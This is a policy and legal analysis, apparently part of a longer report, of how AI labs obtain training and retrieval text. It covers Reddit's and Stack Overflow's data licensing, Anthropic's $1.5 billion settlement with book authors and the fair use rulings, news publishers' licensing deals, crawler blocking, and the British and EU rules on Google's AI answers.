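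Within days, Anthropic moved the case to federal court and argued that Reddit's claims were really copyright claims. The argument could have ended the case, because federal copyright law preempts, or overrides, state-law claims that amount to copyright claims. Reddit has no copyright of its own to sue over, and even a copyright owner would have to contend with fair use, which allows some copying without permission.

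Judge Trina Thompson rejected Anthropic's argument on March 30, 2026, and sent the case back to state court. She found that each claim contained an "extra element" beyond copying, such as a broken promise or a bypassed technical safeguard. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted* (2026) concludes that similar claims may now succeed against other AI companies. The ruling settled only which court should hear the case, and Reddit still has to prove its allegations.

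Another judge of the same federal court, William Alsup, had taken a different view in 2024. The social network X had sued Bright Data, a company that sells scraped data, on comparable grounds. X doesn't own its users' posts either. Alsup dismissed the complaint, reasoning that X was trying to set up a private copyright system that would conflict with the one Congress had enacted. His objection is serious because a contract that binds everyone who opens a public page gives a platform almost the same power as owning the posts, without the limits that copyright law places on owners. The objection is weaker where a crawler burdens the servers or keeps posts that their authors have deleted.

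The planned logins could strengthen Reddit's legal position. In a separate 2024 case, a federal judge held that Meta's terms of use did not forbid Bright Data from collecting public pages while logged out. A company that must open an account to read anything will find it much harder to claim that it never agreed to the terms.

Reddit also sued the AI search company Perplexity and three data-collection companies, SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy, in New York in October 2025. It accuses them of taking Reddit posts from Google's results pages by getting around SearchGuard, Google's system for blocking automated visitors. US law forbids bypassing technical protections on copyrighted works. On July 31, 2026, a judge let Reddit's claim under that law go ahead against SerpApi but dismissed others, including unfair competition and unjust enrichment, which are also among Reddit's claims against Anthropic.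 A post on the blog Techdirt objects that Reddit is suing over copyrights it doesn't hold and pages that belong to Google.

Rijo reports that SerpApi answered in August with antitrust counterclaims, alleging that since July 2024 Reddit has served Google a robots.txt file that permits crawling and everyone else one that forbids it. Bing, DuckDuckGo and two smaller search engines, Mojeek and Qwant, could no longer index new discussions. The programmer Willison (2024) found the two versions at the time by fetching the file through one of Google's testing tools. That makes the difference in treatment hard to deny, but SerpApi still has to show that this treatment broke competition law.

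### Stack Overflow's missing questions

Stack Overflow followed the same strategy. It announced an agreement with Google in February 2024 and one with OpenAI that May, and it sells access through a service called OverflowAPI. Its legal position is weaker than Reddit's in one respect, because users publish their answers under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy and adapt them, even commercially, provided they credit the author and share adaptations on the same terms. Users have already given everyone this permission, so Stack Overflow can't charge for it, but it can charge for a convenient and current supply, and perhaps for sparing a lab a dispute over whether a model breaks the licence when it repeats an answer without naming the author.

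The supply is shrinking, however. Stack Overflow's users posted more than 200,000 questions a month at the peak in 2014, but only about 4,000 in December 2025.

The best-known attempt to measure ChatGPT's effect on Stack Overflow activity is *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024) by del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs. The number of weekly posts had been falling for years, by roughly 7,000 a year. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, it dropped from about 60,000 to about 40,000. To separate ChatGPT's effect from the older trend, they used difference-in-differences, comparing the change on Stack Overflow with the change on similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less.

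Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared Stack Overflow with four other sites. Two were Russian and Chinese sites for programmers, chosen because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in either country. The other two were mathematics forums, chosen because ChatGPT was then poor at mathematics. After six months, Stack Overflow had lost 25% of its posts relative to the comparison sites. Posts would show a relative loss of that size if, for instance, they fell by a third on Stack Overflow and by 11% on the other sites, since 0.67 / 0.89 is about 0.75. The researchers consider 25% a lower bound, because some people in Russia and China used ChatGPT anyway and some mathematicians tried it too.

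The decline was steeper for the most widely used programming languages, for which ChatGPT had the most training text. Votes per post hardly changed, and experienced users cut back about as much as newcomers, so Stack Overflow was losing good questions and answers as well as repetitive ones.

The fall could have other causes. Many programmers had long complained that moderators closed their questions too readily. Software companies were laying people off in late 2022 after a boom during the pandemic, and discussions had been moving to GitHub and chat groups. The comparison accounts well for slow trends and for anything that affected all five sites, but less well for a shock that hit English-speaking programmers hardest, as the layoffs may have done. Russia and China also had upheavals that winter.

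Another study makes layoffs a less likely explanation. In *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (2024), Burtch, Lee and Chen found that visits and questions on Stack Overflow declined, especially on topics ChatGPT handled well, while Reddit's communities for programmers showed no decline. Laid-off programmers would presumably have posted less in both places. Burtch and colleagues suggest that social ties among users protected Reddit. ChatGPT was very likely the main cause of the sudden drop in early 2023. No comparable study covers the much larger loss since then, but stronger models, coding assistants and the lack of activity on the site itself have probably all contributed.

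The questions programmers now ask ChatGPT go into OpenAI's interaction logs instead of a public archive that any lab can read. Labs with few users therefore lose a source of data that labs with many users now collect privately.

### What users receive

Neither Reddit nor Stack Overflow shares its licensing income with the people who wrote the posts. When Reddit went public, it invited up to 75,000 of its most active users and moderators to buy shares at the offering price, and it pays some contributors whose posts earn awards from other users. Neither benefit depends on whether a lab trains on someone's comments. If Reddit's licences brought in $140 million in 2025, an equal split among the 116 million daily visitors it reported that autumn (Reddit, 2025) would have given each about $1.20. Most visitors write little, so regular contributors could have expected a larger share, but still much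 less than a wage.

Users consent through the terms they accept when they join. Under Reddit's privacy policy, people who use the site are directing the company to share their information publicly. Most of the archive dates from before anyone was selling it to AI labs. Licensed buyers must respect deletions, according to Reddit's complaint against Anthropic, but scrapers are not notified of them. Deleting a post from a dataset also does not remove its influence on a model already trained on it.

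In May 2024, after Stack Overflow made a deal with OpenAI, some users deleted their best answers or replaced them with protest messages. Moderators restored the text and suspended several accounts. The Creative Commons licence on the answers is irrevocable, and the site's rules don't let authors remove answers that thousands of people rely on.

### If users owned the posts

The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti compared ownership by companies with ownership by users in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (2020). In their model, a company's output depends on its labour, L, and the data it can use, D:

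Y = D^η × L.

The exponent η measures how strongly output depends on data. If η is 0.06, ten times as much data raises output by about 15% with no extra labour, since 10^0.06 is about 1.15. Because data is nonrival, every company that uses the same data gets this gain at once. The economy as a whole therefore benefits when many companies have access, until the loss of privacy outweighs the extra output.

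In Jones and Tonetti's model, companies that own the data use too much of it themselves, because they don't fully count their customers' loss of privacy. They also sell too little to others, because a buyer might use it to drive them out of business. When consumers own the data, they weigh the price against their privacy and sell to many companies, since it makes little difference to them which company wins. In the model, consumer ownership comes close to the best possible outcome, while a ban on all sharing does much worse than either form of ownership.

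The prediction about companies fits Reddit rather well. Reddit has considered withholding its posts from Google because Google's answers replace visits to Reddit, and it shut out small search engines, such as Mojeek, that might have used the posts without harming it. If each post had its own owner, those owners would have had no reason to refuse Mojeek, and they might have sold to Anthropic, which would have made the lawsuit unnecessary.

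Reddit's users own their posts, and because Reddit's licence is non-exclusive, they could offer the same comments to another lab. But they have no buyer, because one person's comments make no measurable difference to a model, and a reply is often meaningless without the post above it. Jones and Tonetti solve this problem with an intermediary that gathers everyone's data and makes no profit because it faces competition. A real intermediary for Reddit posts would need agreements with millions of people and a way to deliver whole threads, and only Reddit has both.

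Stack Overflow fits less well with Jones and Tonetti's model, in which data is a by-product of what people buy and never runs short as long as they keep buying. The site's open licence has long allowed the wide use of data that Jones and Tonetti recommend, though without payment to anyone. AI labs used the site's answers to build chatbots that gave programmers less reason to write new ones. Paying contributors might have kept some of them, but programmers who get a working answer from a chatbot have no need to post the question.

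## Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with book authors

Reddit has to rely on contract and similar claims because it doesn't own its users' posts. Book authors and publishers own the copyright in their books, so they can sue a lab that copies them, and the threat of a lawsuit affects what they can charge for a licence. A lab that expects a court to make it pay thousands of dollars per book would rather buy a licence for a few hundred, but if it expects the court to let it train on any book it has bought, it has little reason to pay more than the price of a copy.

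American courts have not yet decided which expectation is right. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, the largest copyright class action settlement in history. But the settlement was for downloading pirated books. The judge who found those downloads unlawful had also ruled that training on books was legal.

### Fair use and statutory damages

Copying needs no permission if it is fair use. Judges decide this by weighing four factors, as the law firm Reed Smith explains in *When Standards Become Law, Fair Use Kicks In*: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it was copied, and the effect on its market. No single factor decides the outcome. Under the first factor, judges look mainly at whether the use is transformative, meaning it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original. Labs copy whole books, many of them highly creative,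 so their defence depends mostly on the first and fourth factors.

A copyright owner who wins can ask for statutory damages, which do not require proof of loss. The normal range is $750 to $30,000 per work. The maximum rises to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, and the minimum can fall to $200 if the infringer had no reason to know it was infringing. Owners can claim these sums only if they registered the work with the US Copyright Office in time. Because the damages are per work, downloading a large collection can make the total very large.

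### How Anthropic got its books

Anthropic downloaded at least five million books in June 2021 from Library Genesis (LibGen), a pirate library, according to Judge William Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* (2025). In July 2022 it downloaded at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror, a copy of another pirate site. According to Alsup's *Order on Class Certification* (2025), an Anthropic co-founder messaged colleagues "just in time!" when the mirror became available. Anthropic later bought print books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper.

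Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic in 2024. In June 2025 Alsup ruled separately on three uses of the books. *Anthropic AI decision on copyright fair use* (Sookman, 2025) reproduces his summary. Alsup held that training was fair use because it was "exceedingly transformative". The authors had not alleged that Claude gave users copies of their books, and he compared the model to a reader who learns from books how to write. He held that scanning the purchased books was also fair use, because Anthropic replaced each paper copy with a digital one and did not share the digital copies.

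Judge Alsup ruled that keeping the pirated books was not fair use. Anthropic had stored them as a permanent, general-purpose library, even after deciding not to train on some of them again. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025) quotes a passage in which Alsup went further, calling the piracy of books that were available for purchase "inherently, irredeemably infringing" even if a lab used them only for training and then deleted them. He added that he did not need to decide the case on that basis, so his ruling leaves some doubt about labs that delete pirated books immediately after training on them.

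### From three authors to half a million books

Three authors suing over a handful of books posed little threat to Anthropic, but in July 2025 Alsup certified a class action, which allows a few people to sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. The class covered the copyright owners of books from LibGen and PiLiMi. According to the law firm Benesch, he excluded the books Anthropic had bought and scanned, and also left out a third pirate collection, Books3, because its files were harder to identify.

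Anthropic asked an appeals court to review the decision, complaining that the class had nearly seven million potential claimants, according to Law360's *Anthropic Asks 9th Circ. To Review Authors' Class Cert* (2025). At $150,000 each, five million books alone would have meant $750 billion in damages. JURIST's *US federal judge certifies class action against Anthropic over AI training piracy* reports that Anthropic had argued that such large potential damages ruled out a class action, but Alsup disagreed. He set the trial for December 2025. The two sides agreed on the main terms of a settlement in August, before the appeals court had decided whether to review the decision.

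The final list contained 482,460 works, or about 7% of the number of files Anthropic downloaded. To qualify, a book had to have a standard identifier, such as an ISBN, and its owner had to have registered the copyright within five years of publication. The registration also had to come before Anthropic's download or within three months of publication. Many of the excluded files were presumably duplicates or unregistered books. The settlement pays nothing for works that are not on the list, although their owners can still sue.

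The table shows what different awards per work would have cost Anthropic for the books on the list.

| Basis | Per work | Total |
|---|---:|---:|
| Minimum, innocent infringement | $200 | $96 million |
| Minimum, ordinary infringement | $750 | $362 million |
| Settlement | $3,109 | $1.5 billion |
| Maximum, ordinary infringement | $30,000 | $14.5 billion |
| Maximum, wilful infringement | $150,000 | $72.4 billion |

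The settlement is about four times the ordinary minimum award and 2% of the maximum. Some authors objected that this was too little. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who approved the settlement, replied that they could have lost at trial and received nothing, and that an award of many billions might not have survived an appeal.

For Anthropic, a one-in-fifty chance of having to pay $150,000 per book has an expected cost of $3,000 per book, even if every other outcome costs nothing. The settlement figure therefore mostly reflects the risk of a ruinous verdict, and is almost no guide to how much a book improves a language model.

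### Who gets the money

Judge Martínez-Olguín gave the settlement final approval on July 20, 2026. By April, owners had claimed 91.3% of the works, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). Only 350 owners had validly opted out, for 1,802 works. The authors' lawyers first asked for $300 million in fees, then $187.5 million, and the judge awarded them $101.6 million. After fees, expenses and $15,000 for each of the three lead plaintiffs, about $1.38 billion remains, not counting interest. That is roughly $2,860 for each work on the list, or $3,130 if only the works claimed by April share it.

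When an author and a publisher both own rights in a book, they divide its payment. They can follow their contract or, except for educational works, choose a default split. With an even split, each would get about $1,430 from a payment of $2,860. If they cannot agree, a court-appointed special master decides, and neither side can appeal. Two authors objected that the process left out literary agents and that the special master would favour publishers. The judge rejected both objections.

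Anthropic is paying in four instalments, the last due in September 2027. The first payments to authors and publishers were due by November 15, 2026, under a court-approved notice, according to PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic settlement* (2026). Two law firms have appealed, but only because the judge excluded them from the lawyers' fees, according to Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*.

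### Kadrey v. Meta and market dilution

Two days after Alsup's fair use ruling, another judge on the same court, Vince Chhabria, decided a similar case that thirteen authors had brought against Meta. Publishers Weekly's *Meta Wins AI Copyright Case, but Judge Writes Roadmap for Authors' Revenge* reports that Meta had first tried to license books from publishers. Meta then took them from pirate libraries. Chhabria agreed with Alsup that training was transformative, but thought it could still seriously harm the market for books.

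Chhabria's theory, called market dilution, is that a model trained on books can produce so many competing books that human authors sell fewer, even if it never copies a sentence. He expected little harm to famous authors but more to unknown ones, because a flood of machine-written books could keep the next Agatha Christie from being noticed. Alsup had rejected this argument, saying that authors might as well complain about schools teaching children to write well. Chhabria found the comparison unconvincing because no schoolchild can produce countless books in a fraction of the usual time.

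Meta won anyway because the authors offered no meaningful evidence of dilution. They argued instead that Meta's model could reproduce short passages from their books and that they had lost the chance to sell training licences. Chhabria called both arguments "clear losers", according to Law360's *Meta Beats 'Half-Hearted' Harm Args In AI Fair Use Suit*. He did not think Meta's use of pirated copies defeated its fair use defence, but he left open a separate claim about its downloading of books through peer-to-peer networks. His decision binds only the thirteen authors, and he predicted that authors with better evidence would often win.

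Authors will struggle to produce evidence of dilution. A novelist could show that machine-written romances have reduced sales of romances in general, but the model would probably write them just as well if it had never seen her novel. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) argues that individual copyrights are a poor fit for such collective harms. This objection is strong against a single author but weaker against a large class, since a model trained on no copyrighted novels might well write worse ones.

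### The first appeals court ruling

In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled for the first time on whether training AI on copyrighted text can be fair use. The case, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), concerned a start-up that built a search tool for lawyers. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal database whose editors write headnotes, which are short statements of the points of law in each court decision. A contractor for Ross used thousands of headnotes to write questions for about 25,000 training memos, each pairing a question with passages from court decisions. Ross's tool was trained on these memos to identify which passages answer a lawyer's question.

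The court held that this was not fair use because Ross had used the headnotes for a very similar purpose and wanted to compete directly with Westlaw. Ross had compared the two products in its advertisements, and some law firms had switched. It is less clear whether the ruling will hurt the large labs, because Ross's tool quoted court decisions and did not write anything new. Jahner (2026) points out in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that the tool also competed with its source more directly than a chatbot does. The decision does not bind courts in California or New York, where authors have sued the largest labs.

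In the earlier trial ruling against Ross, the judge counted damage to a potential market for training data as a harm to Thomson Reuters, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Court Rules That Developer's Use of Copyrighted Material to Train AI*. That part of the ruling could matter more for book prices. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost training licences. Their reasoning avoids a circular argument, because an owner loses licence fees only if the lab needed a licence, which is the question the court has to decide.

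A New York court will soon have to rule on this question in the authors' case against OpenAI and Microsoft. Both sides have filed their final briefs, as the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026) reports, but the court has not yet held a hearing. Each side can cite an earlier decision by the appeals court that covers New York. In 1994 that court counted lost licence fees against the oil company Texaco, whose researchers had photocopied journal articles, because publishers already had a working system for selling permissions. In 2006 it held that an owner cannot prevent a transformative use simply by offering to sell licences for it.

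The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, tells the New York court that "robust" markets for training licences already exist. But the evidence for an established market in books is thin, since most of the deals it cites are for news, photographs or music, and only one, by Princeton University Press, clearly involves books. Sag replies that licences which provide access or avoid a lawsuit do not prove a wider market exists, and that licensing at the scale of the internet is impossible.

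### A market price or a penalty for piracy

Some would see the settlement as the start of a market price for books. It gives authors and publishers a public figure, about $3,000 per book, to cite in negotiations. Other labs that downloaded pirated books may face similar claims. Even after the settlement, authors can still sue Anthropic over what its models write and over anything it did on or after August 25, 2025.

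The terms fit better with a penalty for piracy than with a payment for training data. Anthropic received no licence to train on the books and must destroy the pirated files. It also told the court that none of its commercially released models had trained on the LibGen or PiLiMi collections, so by its account the $1.5 billion did not pay for training used in any product. When some authors asked for a licensing scheme or a ban on training with scanned books, the judge said these requests went beyond the settlement. Anthropic can continue to buy and scan books.

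If Alsup's view of training prevails, a licence will be worth far less than $3,000. Suppose a lab can buy and scan a used book for $10 and thinks there is a 5% chance that a higher court will later call this infringement and award the minimum of $750. The expected cost is $10 + 0.05 × $750, or about $48, so a licence is worth at most that much to the lab, plus any saving in legal fees. If a ruling against OpenAI in New York raised the chance to 50%, the limit would rise to $385. The New York decision could therefore affect what labs offer for books more than Anthropic's settlement has.

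At a market price of $3,000 per book, a small lab could not afford most books. Buying the rights to 10,000 would cost $30 million, plus the cost of negotiating with thousands of owners. Large labs could afford this, which would give them an advantage. Small labs would have to rely on books whose copyright has expired and on data that other companies give away.

If the settlement is only a penalty for piracy, a lab could buy and scan the same 10,000 books for about $100,000, at $10 each. A million books would cost $10 million, which is still too much for many small labs. Alsup approved Anthropic's scanning partly because the company kept its copies to itself, so labs could not split the cost by sharing scans. Each would have to buy and scan its own copy of every book, even though one scan could serve them all.

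A small lab also cannot easily afford to test the law. The minimum damages are the same for a start-up as for Anthropic, so 10,000 pirated books would normally cost it at least $7.5 million if it lost. Winning could be expensive too. The Anthropic case never went to trial, yet the authors' lawyers valued their time at $27 million, including work still to come. According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), Ross shut down its search tool in 2021, five years before the appeals court ruled, because of the cost of Thomson Reuters' lawsuit.

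## News publishers' licences, crawler blocks and dependence on Google

News publishers ought to be in a better position than book publishers to charge AI labs. A lab needs nothing more from a book's publisher once it has scanned the book, but a newspaper writes new articles every day and can restrict access to them before any lab has a copy. A few large news companies now earn tens of millions of dollars a year from labs, but most earn nothing. Until June 2026, news sites had no practical way to keep their articles out of Google's AI answers without damaging their place in Google Search.

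### Deals and prices

Rob Kelly, who once ran a magazine company's content licensing business, keeps a list of AI licensing deals that companies have announced or journalists have reported. His newsletter Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026) counts 91 deals by June 2026, 48 of them involving news publishers. OpenAI had signed 24, almost double the number for Microsoft or Meta. By September the list had grown to 99, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). A former Meta dealmaker told Kelly that there could be 50 to 100 private deals for every public one. If that guess is right, there would be more than 4,500 private deals that outsiders can't study.

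Licence prices are known mainly from press reports. *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) and *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) collect several of them.

| Seller | Buyer | Price | Basis |
|---|---|---:|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI | $250 million over five years | Press reports |
| News Corp | Meta | Up to $50 million a year for three years | *Wall Street Journal* report |
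| The New York Times | Amazon | $20–25 million a year | *Wall Street Journal* report |
| Publisher of the *Times of India* | OpenAI | About $5 million a year | Indian trade press |
| Indian Express Group | OpenAI | About $3 million a year | Indian trade press |
| Condé Nast | Meta | Unknown | Two unnamed people confirm the deal |
| Associated Press | Anthropic | Unknown | Two unnamed people confirm the deal |

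News Corp owns *The Wall Street Journal*, so the paper was reporting on its parent company's contract with Meta. The guaranteed sum could be much smaller than the "up to" figure.

Companies disclose much less. People Inc., which publishes *People* magazine, reported $52.7 million of "licensing and other" revenue for the third quarter of 2026 and named Meta and Apple News as significant contributors, but did not say what either pays. One of its executives called the Meta agreement a "multi-year, all-you-can-eat flat access deal", which means the fee does not depend on how many articles Meta's assistant uses.

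The two News Corp deals together bring in at most $100 million a year, about 1% of revenue at the latest quarter's rate of $2.28 billion. Kelly argues that this comparison understates their value, because the articles already exist and a licence costs almost nothing to fulfil. The deals add up to $25 million a quarter before tax, which is noticeable next to the company's net income of $215 million in the latest quarter. Publishers that sue instead have to spend money before they can win any. The New York Times, which sued OpenAI in 2023, recorded $4 million in AI litigation costs in its latest quarter. At that rate it would spend $16 million a year, most of what Amazon reportedly pays it.

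Anthropic was the last large American AI lab to sign a licence with a news publisher. In August 2026, media executives said the company considered its use of their articles fair use and planned no licences. Just before the midterm elections on November 3, it signed with the Associated Press (AP), and Claude showed AP's election-night data with a credit. *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) relays *Adweek*'s original report on the deal. According to *被网站“断粮”，Anthropic首次掏钱买新闻内容授权*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), some publishers had blocked Anthropic's crawlers to make the company negotiate, and Claude struggled with questions about recent events without current articles.

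The blocks may have helped bring about this deal, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic will now pay for news in general. AP gets most of its income from licensing. A lab also can't replace AP's election data by rewriting old text, and that data was very valuable on election night.

### From training licences to access licences

In 2024 the vast majority of announced deals included a training licence. By September 2026, Kelly counted only 40 to 50% of deals as emphasising training. Deals for live access or attribution rose from 2 in 2023 to 11 in 2024 and 18 in 2025, and he projected 34 for 2026. By December 2, AP (2026) had announced another such deal, which makes AP news available to users of Apple's Siri AI.

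Jonathan Woahn, who co-founded a company that helps publishers license content to AI products, attributes the change to how often a lab has to pay. Training sets are expensive to assemble, so labs reuse them for later models and buy as little new text as possible. Users, however, ask questions every day, so Woahn expects training payments to stay occasional and access payments to recur. He has a business interest in access licences, but his argument fits Kelly's figures.

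Old copies of a newspaper, like old Reddit posts, are enough for training a model but not for answering questions about today's news. Labs therefore need continuing access to new articles, but that access is scarce only for information that few outlets have. Copyright doesn't protect facts, so if forty sites report the same ruling, a lab needs only one of them. An access licence also does little for a lab that is short of pretraining text, because the model uses the articles to answer questions and isn't trained on them.

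Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) objects that charging only for access lets AI companies train on journalism for free. A model that had never trained on journalism could not turn ten retrieved articles into a readable answer, so publishers should charge for both training and access. The argument is fair about where the value came from but weaker as a negotiating position, because a lab that already has the archive will pay for it only if a court might force it to.

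Licences have not protected publishers' traffic. Brookings reports that publishers with deals at first received noticeably more clicks from AI products than publishers without them. By the last quarter of 2025 that advantage had almost disappeared, and click-through rates from AI systems had fallen to about a sixth of their earlier level.

### Ways to refuse a crawler

A site's robots.txt file lists crawlers by name, and the large labs use different names for different purposes. OpenAI's GPTBot collects pages for training, while OAI-SearchBot finds pages for ChatGPT's search results, so a publisher can disallow GPTBot and still allow OAI-SearchBot. But the publisher has to know the name of every crawler it wants to keep out, and a crawler can use a false name.

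Network companies can enforce a publisher's refusal to be crawled. Cloudflare handles traffic for roughly a fifth of all websites, and requests to those sites reach its machines first. It can recognise many crawlers by their addresses and behaviour, even if they pose as ordinary browsers, and block them. In mid-2025 it began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers and introduced payment per crawl. Under this system, a crawler that requests a page receives a "payment required" code and a price. If its operator accepts, Cloudflare delivers the page, bills the operator and pays the site.

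Payment per crawl is awkward for training because a lab has to buy a page before it can tell whether the page is any good. Ai2 kept about 3.15 billion web documents for Olmo 3, which would have cost around $3 million at a tenth of a cent each. But it started with 252.6 billion documents, many of them duplicates, and buying all of those would have cost about $250 million. Payment per crawl is much better suited to a lab that wants one particular article to answer one question.

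Really Simple Licensing (RSL), launched in September 2025, lets a site publish licensing terms that crawlers can read. The site can ask for credit, a fee for each crawl or a fee each time an AI answer uses the page, rather than only allowing or refusing access. RSL can't block crawlers by itself, so it needs either a network company to enforce the terms or a court to treat them as binding.

### How quickly sites closed

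Longpre and colleagues published the main audit of these refusals, *Consent in Crisis*, in 2024. They examined about 14,000 web domains that supply three widely used training datasets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. Some were the domains that contributed the most text, and 10,000 were a random sample. They tracked each domain's rules from 2016 to April 2024 using archived copies of its robots.txt file and terms of service.

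Between 2023 and 2024, robots.txt files came to fully restrict more than 5% of all tokens in C4 and more than 28% of those from its most actively maintained and important sources. The shares differ because most of the web consists of small or neglected sites whose owners never touch the file. The restrictions therefore fell mainly on the text that labs most want. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4, often on sites whose robots.txt files set different rules.

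These figures measure permission to collect the sites' pages. Anyone can still download C4, which dates from 2019, but labs have lost a clear right to collect the pages published since.

News sites block AI crawlers more often than websites in general do. The marketing software company BuzzStream checked 100 leading British and American news sites in late 2025 and found that 79% blocked at least one crawler that collects training data. About 71% also blocked at least one crawler that fetches pages to answer questions, the use publishers now most want to sell.

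Crawlers obey robots.txt inconsistently. Kim and colleagues at Duke University recorded the behaviour of 130 self-identified bots over 40 days in 2025 while changing the robots.txt files on the sites they visited. Bots obeyed strict rules less often than lenient ones, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file at all. TollBit, a company that charges crawlers on publishers' behalf, reported that the share of AI bot requests ignoring robots.txt rose from about 3% in late 2024 to 13% in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit profits when publishers worry about this. However, neither study can count crawlers that pass for people, so the true share is probably higher.

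### Why publishers could not refuse Google

Google uses a crawler called Googlebot to collect pages for its search engine, and its AI Overviews and AI Mode draw on the same pages. Since 2023 publishers have been able to keep their pages out of training for Google's separate Gemini products by blocking Google-Extended in robots.txt, but this never covered the AI features in search. To stay out of those, a site had to either leave Google's search engine or forbid Google to show any excerpt of its pages, which also made its ordinary search results less attractive.

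If a newspaper gets 40% of its visits from Google and AI answers take away a quarter of those, it loses 10% of its visits overall. It would lose the full 40% by leaving Google's search results, so it stays and supplies material for the AI answers for free. The newspaper doesn't depend on OpenAI or Anthropic for visits in this way, so they must pay for its articles, crawl them without permission or do without them.

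Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, sued Google in Washington in September 2025, alleging that Google lets publishers appear in search only if it can use their articles in AI answers. Google called the claims meritless and said that AI Overviews make people search more and send visitors to a greater variety of sites. Most other publishers' lawsuits are about copyright and are against other companies. Tobitt's list for autumn 2026 includes cases brought by USA Today Co. and more than 30 local newspaper companies against OpenAI, and by a group of Canadian publishers against Anthropic.

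### The British rules and the EU investigation

Britain has gone furthest in regulating Google's use of publishers' pages. In October 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Google had "strategic market status" in search, which lets the CMA set rules for the company. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), issued on June 3, requires Google to let publishers withhold their pages from AI answers and from the training of its AI models. Google may not rank a site lower in ordinary search results for opting out. It must also credit sources clearly and tell publishers how often people see and click on their pages in AI features. Google has had to provide the click figures for users in Britain since December 3, according to Dobler's *Google muss ab 3. Dezember Klicks aus AI Overviews in Großbritannien ausweisen* (2026).

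Google argued that letting publishers refuse page by page would require constant re-crawling and confuse users. It also warned that publishers could free-ride by letting Google cite them, to get traffic, while refusing the training that makes the product possible. The CMA had seen no evidence that page-level refusal needs more crawling, and gave Google nine months, until March 2027, to offer it. Google partly got its way on free-riding, because the CMA didn't require separate switches for training and for answers.

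The rules have some large gaps. Google need not remove pages from models that have already trained on them. It may still use a page whose publisher has refused if the page is in a dataset that anyone can download. Many publishers wanted Google to run separate crawlers for search and AI, so that they could block the AI crawler themselves. The CMA thought this would be about as effective as its own approach but would burden Google more. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (2026), in *KGI Public Comment CMA Google SMS Proposed Conduct Requirements*, criticised the draft for not addressing the causes of Google's market power. The rules also don't require Google to pay publishers, although the CMA says it will work on "a fair exchange of value" if needed.

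Some respondents told the CMA that publishers may feel unable to use the new right, because AI Overviews are so prominent and so many people rely on them. For example, a newspaper might have had 100 visits a day from people asking Google a certain question. Now that Google shows an AI answer, the paper gets 60 visits from the links below the answer and 5 from links inside it. If it alone refuses to let Google use its articles in the answer, Google uses its competitors' articles instead and the paper loses the 5 visits. If all the papers refuse, Google may have nothing to write the answer from, and the paper would then get its 100 visits back.

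When a newspaper withholds a story, competitors can usually fill the gap, but not if the story is exclusive. Refusing AI use page by page is therefore valuable, because a paper could withhold its investigations while leaving its weather and football scores available.

The European Commission opened its own investigation in December 2025. In July 2026 it sent publishers a questionnaire asking whether they would use the AI search opt-out that Google had announced in June and plans to offer worldwide. Their replies could decide the outcome, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026).

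Five French publishing and marketing groups added a complaint in October about the launch of AI Overviews in France, according to *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026). Fines can reach 10% of Google's worldwide revenue. The groups have published no traffic figures, so outsiders can't yet judge their evidence. A separate 2026 EU decision against Google Search under the Digital Markets Act did not cover AI Overviews.

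Turkey's competition authority has gone further than the British rules. Its interim order of October 8 lets news sites leave Google's AI features while staying in search, and also entitles them to non-discriminatory terms based on the value of their content, according to Rijo (2026), *Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews*.

### Whether licensing can supply enough text

The law professor Matthew Sag disputes publishers' claim that their deals prove labs could license everything they train on. In *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale*, Sag (2025) argues that any single work adds approximately nothing to a model trained on trillions of tokens, so a deal is worth the lawyers' time only if the seller controls a huge collection. Few sellers do, and those few have too little text. The New York Times would need about 316,000 years to write the 15 trillion tokens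 that Meta used for Llama 3.

That figure implies that the Times produces about 47 million tokens a year. If its archive held 150 years of output at that rate, a generous assumption, it would contain about 7 billion tokens. A lab would need about 2,100 archives of that size to match Llama 3's training data. If each cost what Amazon reportedly pays the Times, the total would be about $47 billion a year. Sag is plainly right that deals like the existing ones can't supply a pretraining set.

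Collective licensing is the usual proposal for paying large numbers of copyright holders. In music, organisations such as ASCAP sell radio stations a single licence for millions of songs and divide the money among songwriters. Sag argues that this works because ASCAP knows which songs stations play. Nobody can trace which pages shaped a model's answer, so a similar body for text would have to divide its income equally, and most shares would be too small to send (ASCAP makes no bank transfers below $1).

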